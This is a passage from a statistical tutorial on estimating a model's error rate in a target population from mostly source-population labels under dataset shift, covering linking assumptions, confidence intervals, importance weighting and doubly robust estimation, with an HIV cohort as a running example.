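# Estimating a model's risk in a target population from mostly source-population labels

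## The estimation problem and the assumptions that link two populations

Test results show how well a prediction model performs in the population that supplied the test data (the source), but people often use the model in a different population (the target), such as patients at a hospital in another region or next winter's patients. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers study how to estimate performance in the target under names such as dataset shift, domain adaptation and transportability. Labels, the true outcomes the model is meant to predict, are usually plentiful in the source and scarce or missing in the target. The available methods therefore use source labels to help estimate performance in the target, and each relies on an assumption about what the two populations have in common.

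From 2004 to 2011, a study in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, followed 16,667 people who were free of HIV at the start. Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023), in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*, used its records to imitate the estimation problem. They took 12,385 people from urban and rural communities and trained a model on half of them to predict infection from age, sex, marital status, wealth, number of recent partners and two facts about the community. The task was to estimate how often this model would be wrong among 1,418 people from peri-urban communities with little antiretroviral treatment. They used the outcomes of only 50 of these people, picked at random, and held back the rest to check the estimate.

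The 50 outcomes alone gave an error rate of 24%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 36%. The error rate among the people held back was also 24%, so the small sample's estimate was accurate, but the interval was too wide for anyone to know that. The estimate did not use the other half of the urban and rural data, about 6,200 people with known outcomes.

### The model, the loss and the risk

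Each data point consists of inputs X, a label Y and an indicator A. Points from the target population, the one in which people will use the model, carry A = 0. Points from a source population, which supplies labelled data, carry A = 1 (or 2, 3 and so on where there are several). A loss ℓ(x, y) is a number that scores the model on one example, and the risk r is the expected loss in the target population:

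r = E[ℓ(X, Y) | A = 0].

The symbol ρ denotes P(A = 0), the share of all data points that come from the target population. In the HIV exercise, ρ is 50 out of roughly 6,240, or 0.8%. It reflects how the investigators assembled the dataset, not how many people live in each kind of community. Changing ρ does not change r, but a small ρ makes r harder to estimate.

The model, f, is trained on separate data before the estimation begins and stays fixed throughout. If the estimation reused the training data, the average loss would come out too low, because a model fits its own training examples better than new ones. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a milder form of this problem, in which developers reuse one test set over many rounds of revision and information from it leaks into the model.

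Estimating the risk of f doesn't require knowing how f works or assuming that it predicts well. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, treat the model as a black box that could be a deep network or a language model that assigns scores. X can also include variables that the model doesn't use, as in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022). This is useful because those variables may still account for a difference between the populations.

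The choice of loss determines what the risk r measures. With ℓ(x, y) = (y − f(x))², r is the mean squared error. If f outputs a category, a loss of 1 for a wrong category and 0 for a right one makes r the misclassification rate, the quantity estimated in the HIV exercise. Some models output a set of possible labels, C(x), meant to contain the true one with, say, 90% probability. With a loss of 1 when y falls outside C(x) and 0 otherwise, r is the rate at which the set misses the true label. Two models f₁ and f₂ can be compared by using the difference of their losses, ℓ(x, y) = (y − f₁(x))² − (y − f₂(x))². A negative r then means that f₁ has the smaller mean squared error in the target population. An estimator of r that works for a general loss can therefore estimate any of these quantities.

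### Why source labels are worthless without an assumption

The definition of r involves only points with A = 0. Two worlds could have the same distribution of urban and rural data, with the model wrong for one person in five in those data. In one world the model is right about every peri-urban resident, and in the other it is wrong about every one. No amount of urban and rural data can distinguish the two worlds.

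Collecting inputs from the target population does not help either. Suppose the investigators have a questionnaire from every peri-urban resident but no outcomes. The label Y might equal f(X) for all of these people or for none, and both possibilities are consistent with the questionnaires. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) state in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that the task is impossible without assumptions about how the distribution changes. The investigators therefore need a linking assumption, a claim that some part of the distribution is the same in both populations.

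### Four parts that the populations might share

The joint distribution of inputs and labels in population a factors in two ways:

P(X, Y | A = a) = P(X | A = a) · P(Y | X, A = a)

P(X, Y | A = a) = P(Y | A = a) · P(X | Y, A = a)

Each of the four common linking assumptions is the claim that one of these factors does not depend on a.

| Linking assumption | Same in both populations | Free to differ | As an independence |
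|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Y given X | X | Y independent of A, given X |
| Label shift | X given Y | Y | X independent of A, given Y |
| Shared input distribution | X | Y given X | X independent of A |
| Shared label distribution | Y | X given Y | Y independent of A |

The names "covariate shift" and "label shift" describe what changes between the populations, but an estimator relies on what stays the same. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift", and some papers call the two shared-marginal conditions "concept shift" in the features or in the labels. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that some contradicted others. Their own definition requires the inputs to differ between the populations. This requirement makes no difference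 to estimating r, and Qiu and colleagues require only the independence in the last column.

Covariate shift is a natural assumption when similar people have the same chance of each outcome in both populations but the mix of people differs. Morrison and colleagues took a lung cancer model from a screening trial to the wider US population eligible for screening, assuming that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk in both. A difference in the mix alone can change a model's risk substantially. Let m(x) be the conditional loss, the model's expected loss given the input x, and suppose that a model errs on 10% of people under 60 and 30% of older people in both populations. If four-fifths of the source population are under 60, the error rate there is 14%. In a target population with the proportions reversed, it is 26%, although neither the disease nor the model has changed.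 *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) extends the point to true-positive and false-positive rates, which also depend on the mix of inputs.

Label shift fits an outbreak, because the disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still in use in January, when it flags 5% of them. In a hypothetical example, 80% of people with pneumonia cough, as do 10% of everyone else. A person who coughs then has a 0.8% chance of having pneumonia at a prevalence of 0.1%, and a 30% chance at a prevalence of 5%. Covariate shift fails here because the distribution of Y given X has changed, even though that of X given Y has not. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that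 prevalence changes with the seasons, public health measures and demographics.

Source and target share an input distribution when both sets of inputs come from the same pool. For example, a hospital might send a random half of its scans to senior radiologists and the other half to trainees. The scans have the same distribution in both halves, but the two groups may grade the same scan differently. A simpler and more useful case is a random sample of scans that nobody has graded. These source data contain no labels, but they add information about the inputs.

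The shared label distribution is the least familiar of the four. For example, two clinics may each recruit half patients and half healthy volunteers but use different scanners. Y then has the same distribution in both clinics by design, but the images of sick people look different. A disease registry that records how common a condition is in the target population but holds no images would also count as source data of this kind.

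### Causes and effects as a guide

With target inputs but no target labels, the data cannot show which assumption is right. Tasche (2023) makes this point about covariate shift and label shift in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*. In the coughing example, the share of people who cough rises from 10.1% in August to 13.5% in January. Suppose a clinic observes this rise but has no January diagnoses. Under label shift, prevalence must have risen to 5%. Under covariate shift, a cough still means a 0.8% chance of pneumonia, and prevalence is about 0.13%. A model that declares everybody healthy has a misclassification rate equal to the prevalence, so the two assumptions give estimates of r that differ by a factor of about forty, even though the data are the same.

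Investigators therefore look at how the data were generated. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) argues that the process turning a cause into its effect usually does not depend on how often each cause occurs. If the inputs cause the label, that process is P(Y | X), and a change in the distribution of inputs is no reason to expect it to change, which favours covariate shift. The paper's example is gene splicing, in which the cell's machinery may work in much the same way across species whose genetic sequences differ. If the label causes the inputs, the stable process is P(X | Y), which favours label shift. For example, the intention to write a 7 produces the image, and how often people write 7s does not affect what a 7 looks like. This argument makes an assumption plausible but does not prove it, and it requires that no hidden common cause affects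 both X and Y.

For images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, so in that case the disease causes the image. It could, however, change a dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" based on the same photograph. The same images can therefore require different assumptions depending on how the labels were produced. Radiology reports are harder to classify because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the scan.

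How people entered the dataset matters as much as the causal direction, and the two can support different assumptions. Doctors order biopsies only for lesions that look suspicious. The disease causes the appearance, but selection depends on the image alone, so it leaves P(Y | X) intact, as covariate shift requires. However, it also excludes harmless-looking lesions from the source data, which violates overlap, the condition that every kind of input found in the target must also occur in the source. If a hospital instead selected patients by diagnosis, label shift would be the better description. Selection on both image and diagnosis generally preserves neither P(Y | X) nor P(X | Y). Ulichney and Coston study a related complication, in which past decisions about whom to test determine which source patients have labels.

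For the HIV data, Qiu and colleagues reasoned that partners, age and wealth plausibly affect infection, while later infection cannot affect them, so they judged covariate shift the most plausible of the four assumptions and label shift doubtful. They were also wary of both shared-marginal conditions, because the two groups of communities are not random draws from one population. All four assumptions may be false. Moreno-Torres and colleagues described the problem as currently impossible to solve when both factors of a factorisation change.

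### What the investigator has from the target population

How much the linking assumption must provide depends on the target data available. Before the first sale to a new hospital, for instance, a developer may have none, so both factors of the target distribution are unknown. Under covariate shift, m(x) could be estimated from the source, but the proportions in which to average it would still be unknown, so in the age example r could lie anywhere between 10% and 30%. Under label shift, only the frequency of each label is missing, and an epidemiological study may already have measured it.

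More often, inputs arrive without labels. Castro and colleagues describe this as normal after deployment, when scans keep coming and nobody confirms the diagnoses. The investigator can learn the distribution of X in the target population but not that of Y given X. The covariate shift assumption supplies the missing distribution directly, and the label shift assumption lets the investigator derive it with more work. Assuming only that the two populations share an input or label distribution is not enough, because it leaves the relation between inputs and labels in the target undetermined. Ulichney and Coston note that nobody can test covariate shift directly from such data.

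In the HIV exercise, the investigators had a few target examples with both inputs and outcomes. Such examples can be used to estimate any part of the target distribution, and their average loss estimates r without any linking assumption. With so few examples, though, all of these estimates are imprecise. A linking assumption can narrow the interval, and the target labels provide a partial check on whether it holds.

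The most informative setting has many target inputs and a few target labels, so the distribution of X is well known but that of Y given X is known only roughly. Qiu and colleagues describe an investigator who collects unlabelled inputs in a new population, labels some of them, and adds a large labelled dataset from an earlier project. In their notation, the unlabelled inputs get their own value of A, as if they were a source population, and have the same input distribution as the labelled target examples. The earlier dataset adds information about Y given X if covariate shift holds. The input distributions match if the investigator chose at random which inputs to label, but may not if they labelled the interesting cases first.

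## Averaging the loss over a few target labels

The simplest way to estimate the risk is to run the model on the labelled target points, score each prediction and average the scores. If n₀ of the n data points come from the target population, the estimator is

r̂ = (1/n₀) Σ ℓ(Xᵢ, Yᵢ), with the sum over the points that have Aᵢ = 0.

In the HIV exercise the model was wrong about 12 of the 50 people, so r̂ = 0.24.

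The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the investigators could have drawn equals r. Each randomly chosen target point has an expected loss of r, so the mean of 50 of them does too. This requires no linking assumption, as long as the investigators choose at random whom to label. The estimator's weakness is its variance, σ²/n₀, where σ² is the variance of the loss in the target population. The square root of σ²/n₀ is the standard error, the typical distance between r̂ and r.

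### The influence function

The same standard error follows from a second derivation, which also works for more complicated estimators. The error of r̂ is an average over all n data points, source points included:

r̂ − r = (1/n) Σ [1(Aᵢ = 0) / (n₀/n)] · (ℓ(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) − r)

Here 1(Aᵢ = 0) equals 1 for a target point and 0 for a source point. In a large sample n₀/n is close to ρ, the target's share of the data. Replacing it by ρ leaves an average of independent terms, each of which depends on one data point:

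D = (1(A = 0)/ρ) · (ℓ(X, Y) − r)

D is the influence function of r̂, which describes how much one data point contributes to the estimator's error in large samples. Source points contribute nothing. In the HIV exercise 1/ρ is about 125, so D is about 95 for a target person the model got wrong and −30 for one it got right. Dividing by n, we find that each wrong prediction raises the estimate by about 0.015 and each right one lowers it by about 0.005.

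D has mean zero. Only a fraction ρ of the points have a nonzero value, and the factor 1/ρ² scales their variance, so the variance of D is σ²/ρ. The average of n such terms has variance σ²/(ρn), which is σ²/n₀ again. For a loss of 0 or 1, σ² = r(1 − r). With r̂ = 0.24 and n₀ = 50, the standard error is √(0.24 × 0.76/50) = 0.060, and 0.24 ± 1.96 × 0.060 gives the interval 0.12 to 0.36 that Qiu and colleagues reported.

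An influence function is also a derivative, as *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (2017) explains. If a data point gains a tiny extra weight ε in the population, the risk changes by about εD. Statisticians can therefore often derive an influence function from the definition of r before they have an estimator, and then use it to build one.

### The efficiency bound

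Without an assumption linking the two populations, no other formula can get a smaller standard error from the same data. Suppose an investigator knows everything about both populations except one number, ε. As ε rises, target points with high losses become slightly more common, and the source population does not change. Formally, the probability of each data point is multiplied by 1 + εD.

The Cramér–Rao inequality limits how precisely one can estimate a quantity that depends on one unknown number. In this family the risk changes with ε at the rate σ²/ρ, and each data point carries σ²/ρ units of information about ε. The smallest possible variance for an estimate of r is therefore (σ²/ρ)² / (n · σ²/ρ) = σ²/(ρn). Even this investigator, who knows everything except ε, cannot estimate r more precisely than the plain average does. The source data don't help, because their distribution does not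 depend on ε.

The bound applies to regular estimators, those whose error behaves the same way in large samples when the true distribution shifts by an amount too small to detect from the data. This condition excludes estimators such as one that always returns 0.24, which has no variance but is correct only if the true risk happens to be 0.24. Qiu and colleagues prove that r̂ reaches the bound whenever the loss has a finite variance.

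The efficiency bound is the smallest large-sample variance that a regular estimator can reach under a stated assumption. Statisticians usually multiply it by n, which makes it σ²/ρ here, the variance of D. A linking assumption can lower the bound because it rules out some of the ways the populations could differ. Under covariate shift, for example, people with the same characteristics have the same error rate in both populations, so source labels become informative about the target risk.

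Every estimator that uses source data can be judged by comparing its variance with the bound without any assumption. If its variance is a quarter of that of r̂, its interval is half as wide, the same improvement as adding 150 target labels to the original 50.

### How many labels an estimate needs

For a 95% interval of r̂ ± h, the investigator needs about

n₀ = 1.96² · σ² / h²

labels. With an error rate of 0.24, a half-width of 0.03 takes about 780 labels, and 0.01 takes about 7,000. Halving the width always costs four times as many labels. The 1,368 people held back in the HIV exercise gave an interval from 0.22 to 0.26, which is what the formula predicts. Before any labels exist the error rate is unknown, and the cautious choice is r = 0.5, where σ² is largest. A half-width of 0.03 then takes about 1,070 labels.

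Some measures use only part of the sample. Recall is the share of actual positives that a model finds, so only the positive cases count towards n₀. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model finds 264 of the 300 texts that human readers marked as positive. The sample size for recall is 300, however many texts the readers went through. Similarly, if 5 of 50 patients have a disease, an estimate of how often the model misses it is based on only 5 patients.

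The formula also assumes that the labelled points are independent. Suppose the 50 labelled points are scans from ten patients, five from each, and the model is either right about all of a patient's scans or wrong about all of them. The sample then has only ten independent results, and the standard error is 0.135 instead of 0.060. The usual correction adds the covariances between points in the same group to the variance. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated grouped test questions and found that this correction still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and that a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate did better.

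### Rare errors and clean samples

The interval r̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, known as the Wald interval, assumes that r̂ is roughly normally distributed and that the sample gives a good estimate of σ². Both assumptions fail when errors are rare. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) computes how often the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because about 15% of samples have exactly one error, and the interval from such a sample ends just above 0.5% with 591 observations and just below it with 592.

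Bowyer and colleagues found a milder shortfall when they averaged over all possible success rates. With 100 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data, also fell short.

In the extreme case, where the sample contains no errors, the estimated variance is zero and the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0, even though 50 correct predictions don't prove that the model never fails. The exact binomial calculation avoids this. If the true error rate is r, the chance of 50 correct predictions in a row is (1 − r)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% at r = 5.8%, so the investigator can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5.8%. This bound is approximately 3/n₀. Showing in this way that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 labels without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

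Two other intervals suit small samples. The Wilson interval contains every rate r for which r̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from r instead of from r̂. With z = 1.96, it is

(r̂ + z²/2n₀ ± z √(r̂(1 − r̂)/n₀ + z²/4n₀²)) / (1 + z²/n₀)

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It leaves out a rate only if that rate gives a probability below 2.5% to a result at least as high as the observed one, or to a result at least as low. These are the 95% intervals from 50 labels:

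| Errors | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 12 | 12% to 36% | 14% to 37% | 13% to 38% |

The upper limit for zero errors is 7.1% instead of 5.8% because a two-sided interval puts half of the 5% error probability at the lower end. With 12 errors the choice of interval hardly matters, so the Wald interval in the HIV exercise is adequate.

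Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they prefer a simpler version, which adds two errors and two correct predictions to the data and then applies the Wald formula. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because it often contains the true rate more than 95% of the time. It is still the better choice when someone needs a guarantee, such as a regulator who asks for proof that an error rate is below 5%. The Wilson interval has no such guarantee, and at some very low error rates it contains the true rate only about 84% of the time.

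### Losses with heavy tails

The problem can be worse, and harder to see, when losses take values other than 0 and 1. Suppose a model predicts hospital costs, and its squared error is 1 for 999 patients in 1,000 and 1,000 for the remaining one. The risk is about 2. A sample of 50 patients has a 95% chance of containing none of the large errors, in which case it gives an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 0.

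A mistake that happens once in a million cases can dominate the risk if its loss is large enough, and 50 labels will almost never include it. No formula can fix this without further information. As *Demystifying statistical learning based on efficient influence functions* (2021) notes, Bahadur and Savage showed in 1956 that inference about a mean is impossible without some assumption about the tails of the distribution.

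The investigator therefore needs a known upper limit on the loss. Some losses already have one, such as the squared error of a predicted probability, which never exceeds 1. Otherwise the investigator can cap the loss at a value M chosen before seeing the labels, but must then report the risk of the capped loss, which may be well below r.

For losses between 0 and M, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval with a half-width of M√(ln 40 / (2n₀)) that is valid for any sample size. With 50 labels and M = 1, the half-width is 0.19, compared with 0.12 for the Wald interval in the HIV exercise. Hoeffding's interval is this wide because it allows for the largest variance possible for losses between 0 and M, even if the observed losses barely vary.

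*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) gives a newer method that adapts to the variance. It tests a candidate value m for the risk with an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each loss. Before seeing the loss, the gambler picks a number λ, positive or negative, within limits that rule out debt. A loss of ℓ then multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(ℓ − m). If m is the true risk, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The 95% interval contains every m for which the gambler has not reached $20.

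The guarantee holds after every label, so investigators can keep adding labels and stop once the interval is narrow enough. A Wald interval becomes less reliable when used this way. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, proved that betting intervals are narrower in large samples than earlier intervals that adapt to the variance, and close to the narrowest possible.

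### Comparing two models

Averaging the difference between two models' losses, d = ℓ₁ − ℓ₂, over the same labelled points can save many labels. Suppose two models each err on 24% of people, but one is right and the other wrong on only 4%. The variance of d is then 0.04. If the models are tested on separate samples, the variance of the difference is 0.36, so pairing needs about a ninth as many labels per model for the same precision.

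Two similar models are also likely to agree on everyone in a small sample, as two HIV models did when Qiu and colleagues compared them on 50 labels. The average difference and its standard error are then both zero, even though the models may disagree on other people. The exact binomial bound also applies here. If two models agree on 50 random people, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most 5.8% of the population. Their error rates cannot differ by more than the rate of disagreement, so the interval for the difference runs from −5.8 to +5.8 percentage points.

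Finding where the two models disagree takes no labels, only running both on the same inputs. With many unlabelled target inputs, an investigator can measure the disagreement rate precisely and use the available labels on the cases where the models differ. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, use this idea to compare a language model with updated versions of itself. They don't score answers that cancel out of the comparison, but still count those cases in the average. In tests on two small models, this avoided 56% and 90% of the scoring that remained after duplicates were removed.

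When a sample contains a few disagreements, the Wald interval for d is still too narrow. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, every non-Bayesian interval they tried for paired models covered the true difference less often than its stated confidence level in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian interval that allows for correlation between the two models' results, but this interval depends on a prior for that correlation. A betting interval for (d + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, needs no prior and has guaranteed coverage.

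## Covariate shift when the target has no labels

Before a model goes into use, a hospital can often provide its patients' records, but nobody has followed those patients long enough to know who fell ill. The investigator therefore cannot estimate the model's risk by averaging its losses on them. The investigator can use source labels instead under covariate shift, the assumption that the distribution of Y given X is the same in both populations.

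### Two formulas for the risk

The data are n₁ labeled source points and n₀ unlabeled target points. Morrison and colleagues show that these data determine the target risk r under covariate shift and overlap. Overlap means that g(x), the probability that a point with input x comes from the target, is below 1 for every x that occurs in the target.

Under covariate shift, the investigator can learn the conditional loss m(x) from source data. Averaging it over the target's inputs gives the risk:

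r = E[m(X) | A = 0], where m(x) = E[ℓ(X, Y) | X = x, A = 1].

The second formula is a rearrangement of the first. Write p₀(x) and p₁(x) for the share of the target and of the source that has input x, then multiply and divide by p₁(x):

r = Σ p₀(x) m(x) = Σ p₁(x) · [p₀(x)/p₁(x)] · m(x) = E[w(X) ℓ(X, Y) | A = 1], where w(x) = p₀(x)/p₁(x).

The risk is therefore also a weighted average of source losses. The importance weight w(x) is the number of times more common x is in the target than in the source, and the division by p₁(x) is where overlap comes in. By Bayes' rule, the weight is the odds that a point with input x belongs to the target, times a constant:

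w(x) = g(x)/(1 − g(x)) · (1 − ρ)/ρ.

An investigator who collects twice as many target inputs doubles the odds and halves the constant, so the weight stays the same.

Suppose the inputs sort cases into two kinds, easy and hard.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the source | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the target | 30% | 70% |
| Error rate in both populations | 5% | 25% |
| Weight w | 0.375 | 3.5 |

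The model's error rate in the source is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. For the target, the first formula gives 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 25% = 19%, and the second gives 0.8 × 0.375 × 5% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 25% = 19%.

Both calculations would be wrong if the investigator had not recorded which cases were hard. X must include every variable that differs between the populations and affects the loss. Morrison and colleagues call such variables prediction error modifiers.

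### Weights from a classifier

Counting gives the weights when there are only two kinds of case, but it fails with ten continuous inputs because no two people have the same values. Morrison and colleagues and *KMM-CP* (2026) both note that estimating p₀ and p₁ separately and dividing one by the other works badly with more than a few inputs.

The common solution is to train a classifier to tell the populations apart. *Stratified Learning* (2021) traces the idea to Zadrozny, who in 2004 expressed the weights through the probability of belonging to the source, and to Bickel and Scheffer, who in 2007 used logistic regression to estimate it. The investigator pools the inputs from both populations, ignores Y, and fits a model that predicts A from X. Its output is an estimate ĝ(x) of the target share, and the weight is

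ŵ(x) = ĝ(x)/(1 − ĝ(x)) · n₁/n₀.

With 1,000 source and 500 target points in the example, the pool contains 550 hard cases, 350 of them from the target. The classifier should output 350/550 = 0.64 for these cases. The odds are 350/200 = 1.75, and multiplying them by 1,000/500 gives the weight of 3.5.

The classifier's probabilities must be accurate, which is a stricter requirement than assigning most points to the right population. If ĝ(x) is 0.99 where the true probability is 0.98, the classification is the same, but the odds are 99 instead of 49, so the weight is about twice what it should be. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that a classifier close enough to the best possible one yields usable weights, but only after the investigator truncates the largest weights. *KMM-CP* uses kernel mean matching instead of a classifier, choosing weights directly so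 that the weighted source inputs resemble the target inputs.

If a classifier can separate the source and target populations almost perfectly, that is a problem, because it means they hardly overlap. Sometimes the cause is a variable that has no bearing on the loss. For example, a scanner's serial number identifies the hospital with certainty, so including it in X would eliminate overlap for no benefit.

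### What a weighted label is worth

Weighting costs precision. In the example, the 200 hard cases among 1,000 source labels determine 70% of the weighted average, so the estimate depends mostly on a fifth of the data. A common rule of thumb converts this loss into an effective sample size, the number of target labels that would give the same precision:

n_eff = n₁/(1 + Var(w)), estimated by (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

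Here the mean of w² over the source is 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 3.5² = 2.56. The mean of w is 1, so 1 + Var(w) is also 2.56, and 1,000 source labels are worth about 390. Because the weights are squared, rare cases with large weights greatly reduce this number. If only 2% of source cases were hard, each would have a weight of 35 and the 1,000 labels would be worth 41.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, re-examined the derivation of this rule and found it hard to defend even as an approximation. The rule doesn't take the loss into account, and one step in its derivation drops a term that measures whether the weights are large where the loss is far from its mean. The weights are large there in the example, because errors on hard cases are frequent and heavily weighted, and the exact large-sample calculation gives 323 labels instead of 390.

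The rule can also understate how many target labels the source labels are worth. If the model erred on 25% of easy cases and on no hard ones, the 1,000 source labels would be worth about 1,800 target labels, because four-fifths of them would be for easy cases, the only group where the loss varies. The rule can never give a figure above n₁.

The effective sample size rule fails worst when overlap fails completely. If the source had no hard cases, all 1,000 source points would get a weight of 0.3, and the rule would give an effective sample size of 1,000, even though the target error rate could be anything from 1.5% to 71.5%. Checking the average weight catches this case, because correct weights average 1 over the source and these average 0.3.

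### Modelling the conditional loss

The first formula suggests a different estimator. Fit a model m̂(x) that predicts the loss from the inputs, using the labelled source points, and average its predictions over the target inputs:

r̂ = (1/n₀) Σ m̂(Xᵢ), with the sum over the points that have Aᵢ = 0.

When Y is 0 or 1 and f outputs a probability, the investigator only needs to estimate p(x), the probability that Y = 1. The expected Brier loss, the squared error of the predicted probability, is then

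m(x) = p(x)(1 − f(x))² + (1 − p(x)) f(x)².

If an investigator used f itself to estimate p, m̂ would equal f(1 − f). That estimate is correct only if the model's probabilities are correct, which is what the investigator is trying to test. The second model must therefore use more inputs than f or be more flexible.

This estimator has no large weights, so its variance is usually smaller than that of the weighted estimator. But it also makes predictions for target inputs unlike anything in the source, and its output doesn't show which predictions are extrapolations.

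Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, suggest weighting when the investigators understand how people came to be in one group or the other, or when the outcome is very rare, and modelling the loss when the process behind the outcomes is better understood. Their problem has the same mathematical form as this one. They estimate how well a model predicts cardiovascular disease in people who take no statins, using data in which some people had started taking them. The untreated people supply the labels, and the target is the whole population if nobody were treated.

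### The doubly robust estimator

Usually the investigator understands neither process well. The doubly robust estimator uses both models:

r̂ = (1/n₀) Σ m̂(Xᵢ) + (1/n₁) Σ ŵ(Xᵢ) · (ℓ(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) − m̂(Xᵢ)).

The first sum, over the target points, is the conditional-loss estimate. The second, over the source points, corrects it by adding up the errors in the predicted losses, weighted to match the target.

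Suppose that in the example m̂ predicts an error rate of 9% for every case, easy or hard. The first term is then 9%. The residuals average −4 percentage points for easy cases and +16 for hard ones, so the second term is 0.3 × (−4) + 0.7 × 16 = 10 points, and the total is the correct 19%. Now suppose that m̂ is right but the weights are wrong, with every source point weighted equally. The first term is 19%, and the residuals average zero in each group, so the second term is zero and the estimate is still 19%. If both mistakes occur, the estimate is 9%, the source error rate.

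For fixed m̂ and ŵ, the bias has an exact expression, which *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* gives in a more general form:

E[r̂] − r = E[(w(X) − ŵ(X)) · (m̂(X) − m(X)) | A = 1].

The bias of the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of the errors in the weights and the loss model, so it is zero if either is correct. This property is called double robustness. Suppose the estimated weight of hard cases is 3 instead of 3.5 and their estimated error rate is 20% instead of 25%. Weighting alone is then off by 2.5 percentage points and loss modelling alone by 3.5, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.5.

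The product form matters most for confidence intervals. The standard error of r̂ shrinks like n^(−1/2), and an interval built from it is valid only if the bias shrinks faster. The errors of flexible machine-learning models usually shrink more slowly than n^(−1/2), so weighting or loss modelling alone would leave a bias larger than the standard error. In the doubly robust estimator, it is enough for each of the two errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), because their product then shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). With 10,000 observations, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01. One model's error may shrink more slowly than n^(−1/4) if the other's shrinks fast enough to compensate.

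If one model is wrong, r̂ still converges to r, but the interval may not be valid. Testa, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap* that the interval is then valid only if the other model is right and can be learned at roughly the rate of a model with a few parameters.

Morrison and colleagues derive the influence function of r under the two conditions:

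D = (1/ρ) · [1(A = 0)(m(X) − r) + 1(A = 1) · g(X)/(1 − g(X)) · (ℓ(X, Y) − m(X))].

The variance of D is the efficiency bound under covariate shift when there are no target labels. With v(x) for the variance of the loss given x, the variance of r̂ is approximately

Var(m(X) | A = 0)/n₀ + E[w(X)² v(X) | A = 1]/n₁.

With 500 target inputs and 1,000 source labels, the two variance terms in the example are 0.000017 and 0.000465. The standard error is 0.022, so the 95% interval is 19% plus or minus 4.3 points, about as wide as 320 target labels would give. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the source labels, so more target inputs would barely narrow the interval.

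### Cross-fitting

The expression for the bias treats m̂ and ŵ as fixed functions, which is wrong if the same source points both train m̂ and supply the residuals. In the extreme case, m̂ memorises every source loss, so all the residuals are zero and the correction disappears, however inaccurate m̂ is elsewhere. *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022) calls this reuse of the data "double-dipping".

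Cross-fitting ensures that no point is scored by a nuisance model trained on it. The investigator randomly splits the data into, say, five parts, trains both nuisance models on four of them, and computes the terms of r̂ on the fifth. Repeating this with each part held out in turn lets the average use every point. The split must include the unlabelled target inputs, because ĝ is trained on them.

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) reports a simulation in which overfitted nuisance models, fitted on the full sample, produced estimates that clustered clearly below the true value. Cross-fitting removed the bias. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) later used simulations to test cross-fitting and the bias correction separately. Cross-fitting brought little benefit to estimators without the bias correction, and corrected estimators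 often had unreliable intervals when they were not cross-fitted. The alternative to cross-fitting is to use only simple nuisance models, such as logistic regression, which cannot memorise the data.

### A simulation and a lung cancer model

Morrison and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated data in which they knew the true risk. Each dataset had 1,000 observations, 61% of them from the source on average, and ten correlated inputs. The first three inputs and their squares determined both the chance of belonging to the source and the chance that Y = 1. The model under test was a logistic regression without the squares, trained on two-thirds of the source data. A "right" nuisance model included the squares and a "wrong" one left them out. These are the average errors in the estimated Brier loss over 1,000 datasets:

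| Estimator | Nuisance models | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|
| Source average | none | −12% |
| Weighting | right | 0.07% |
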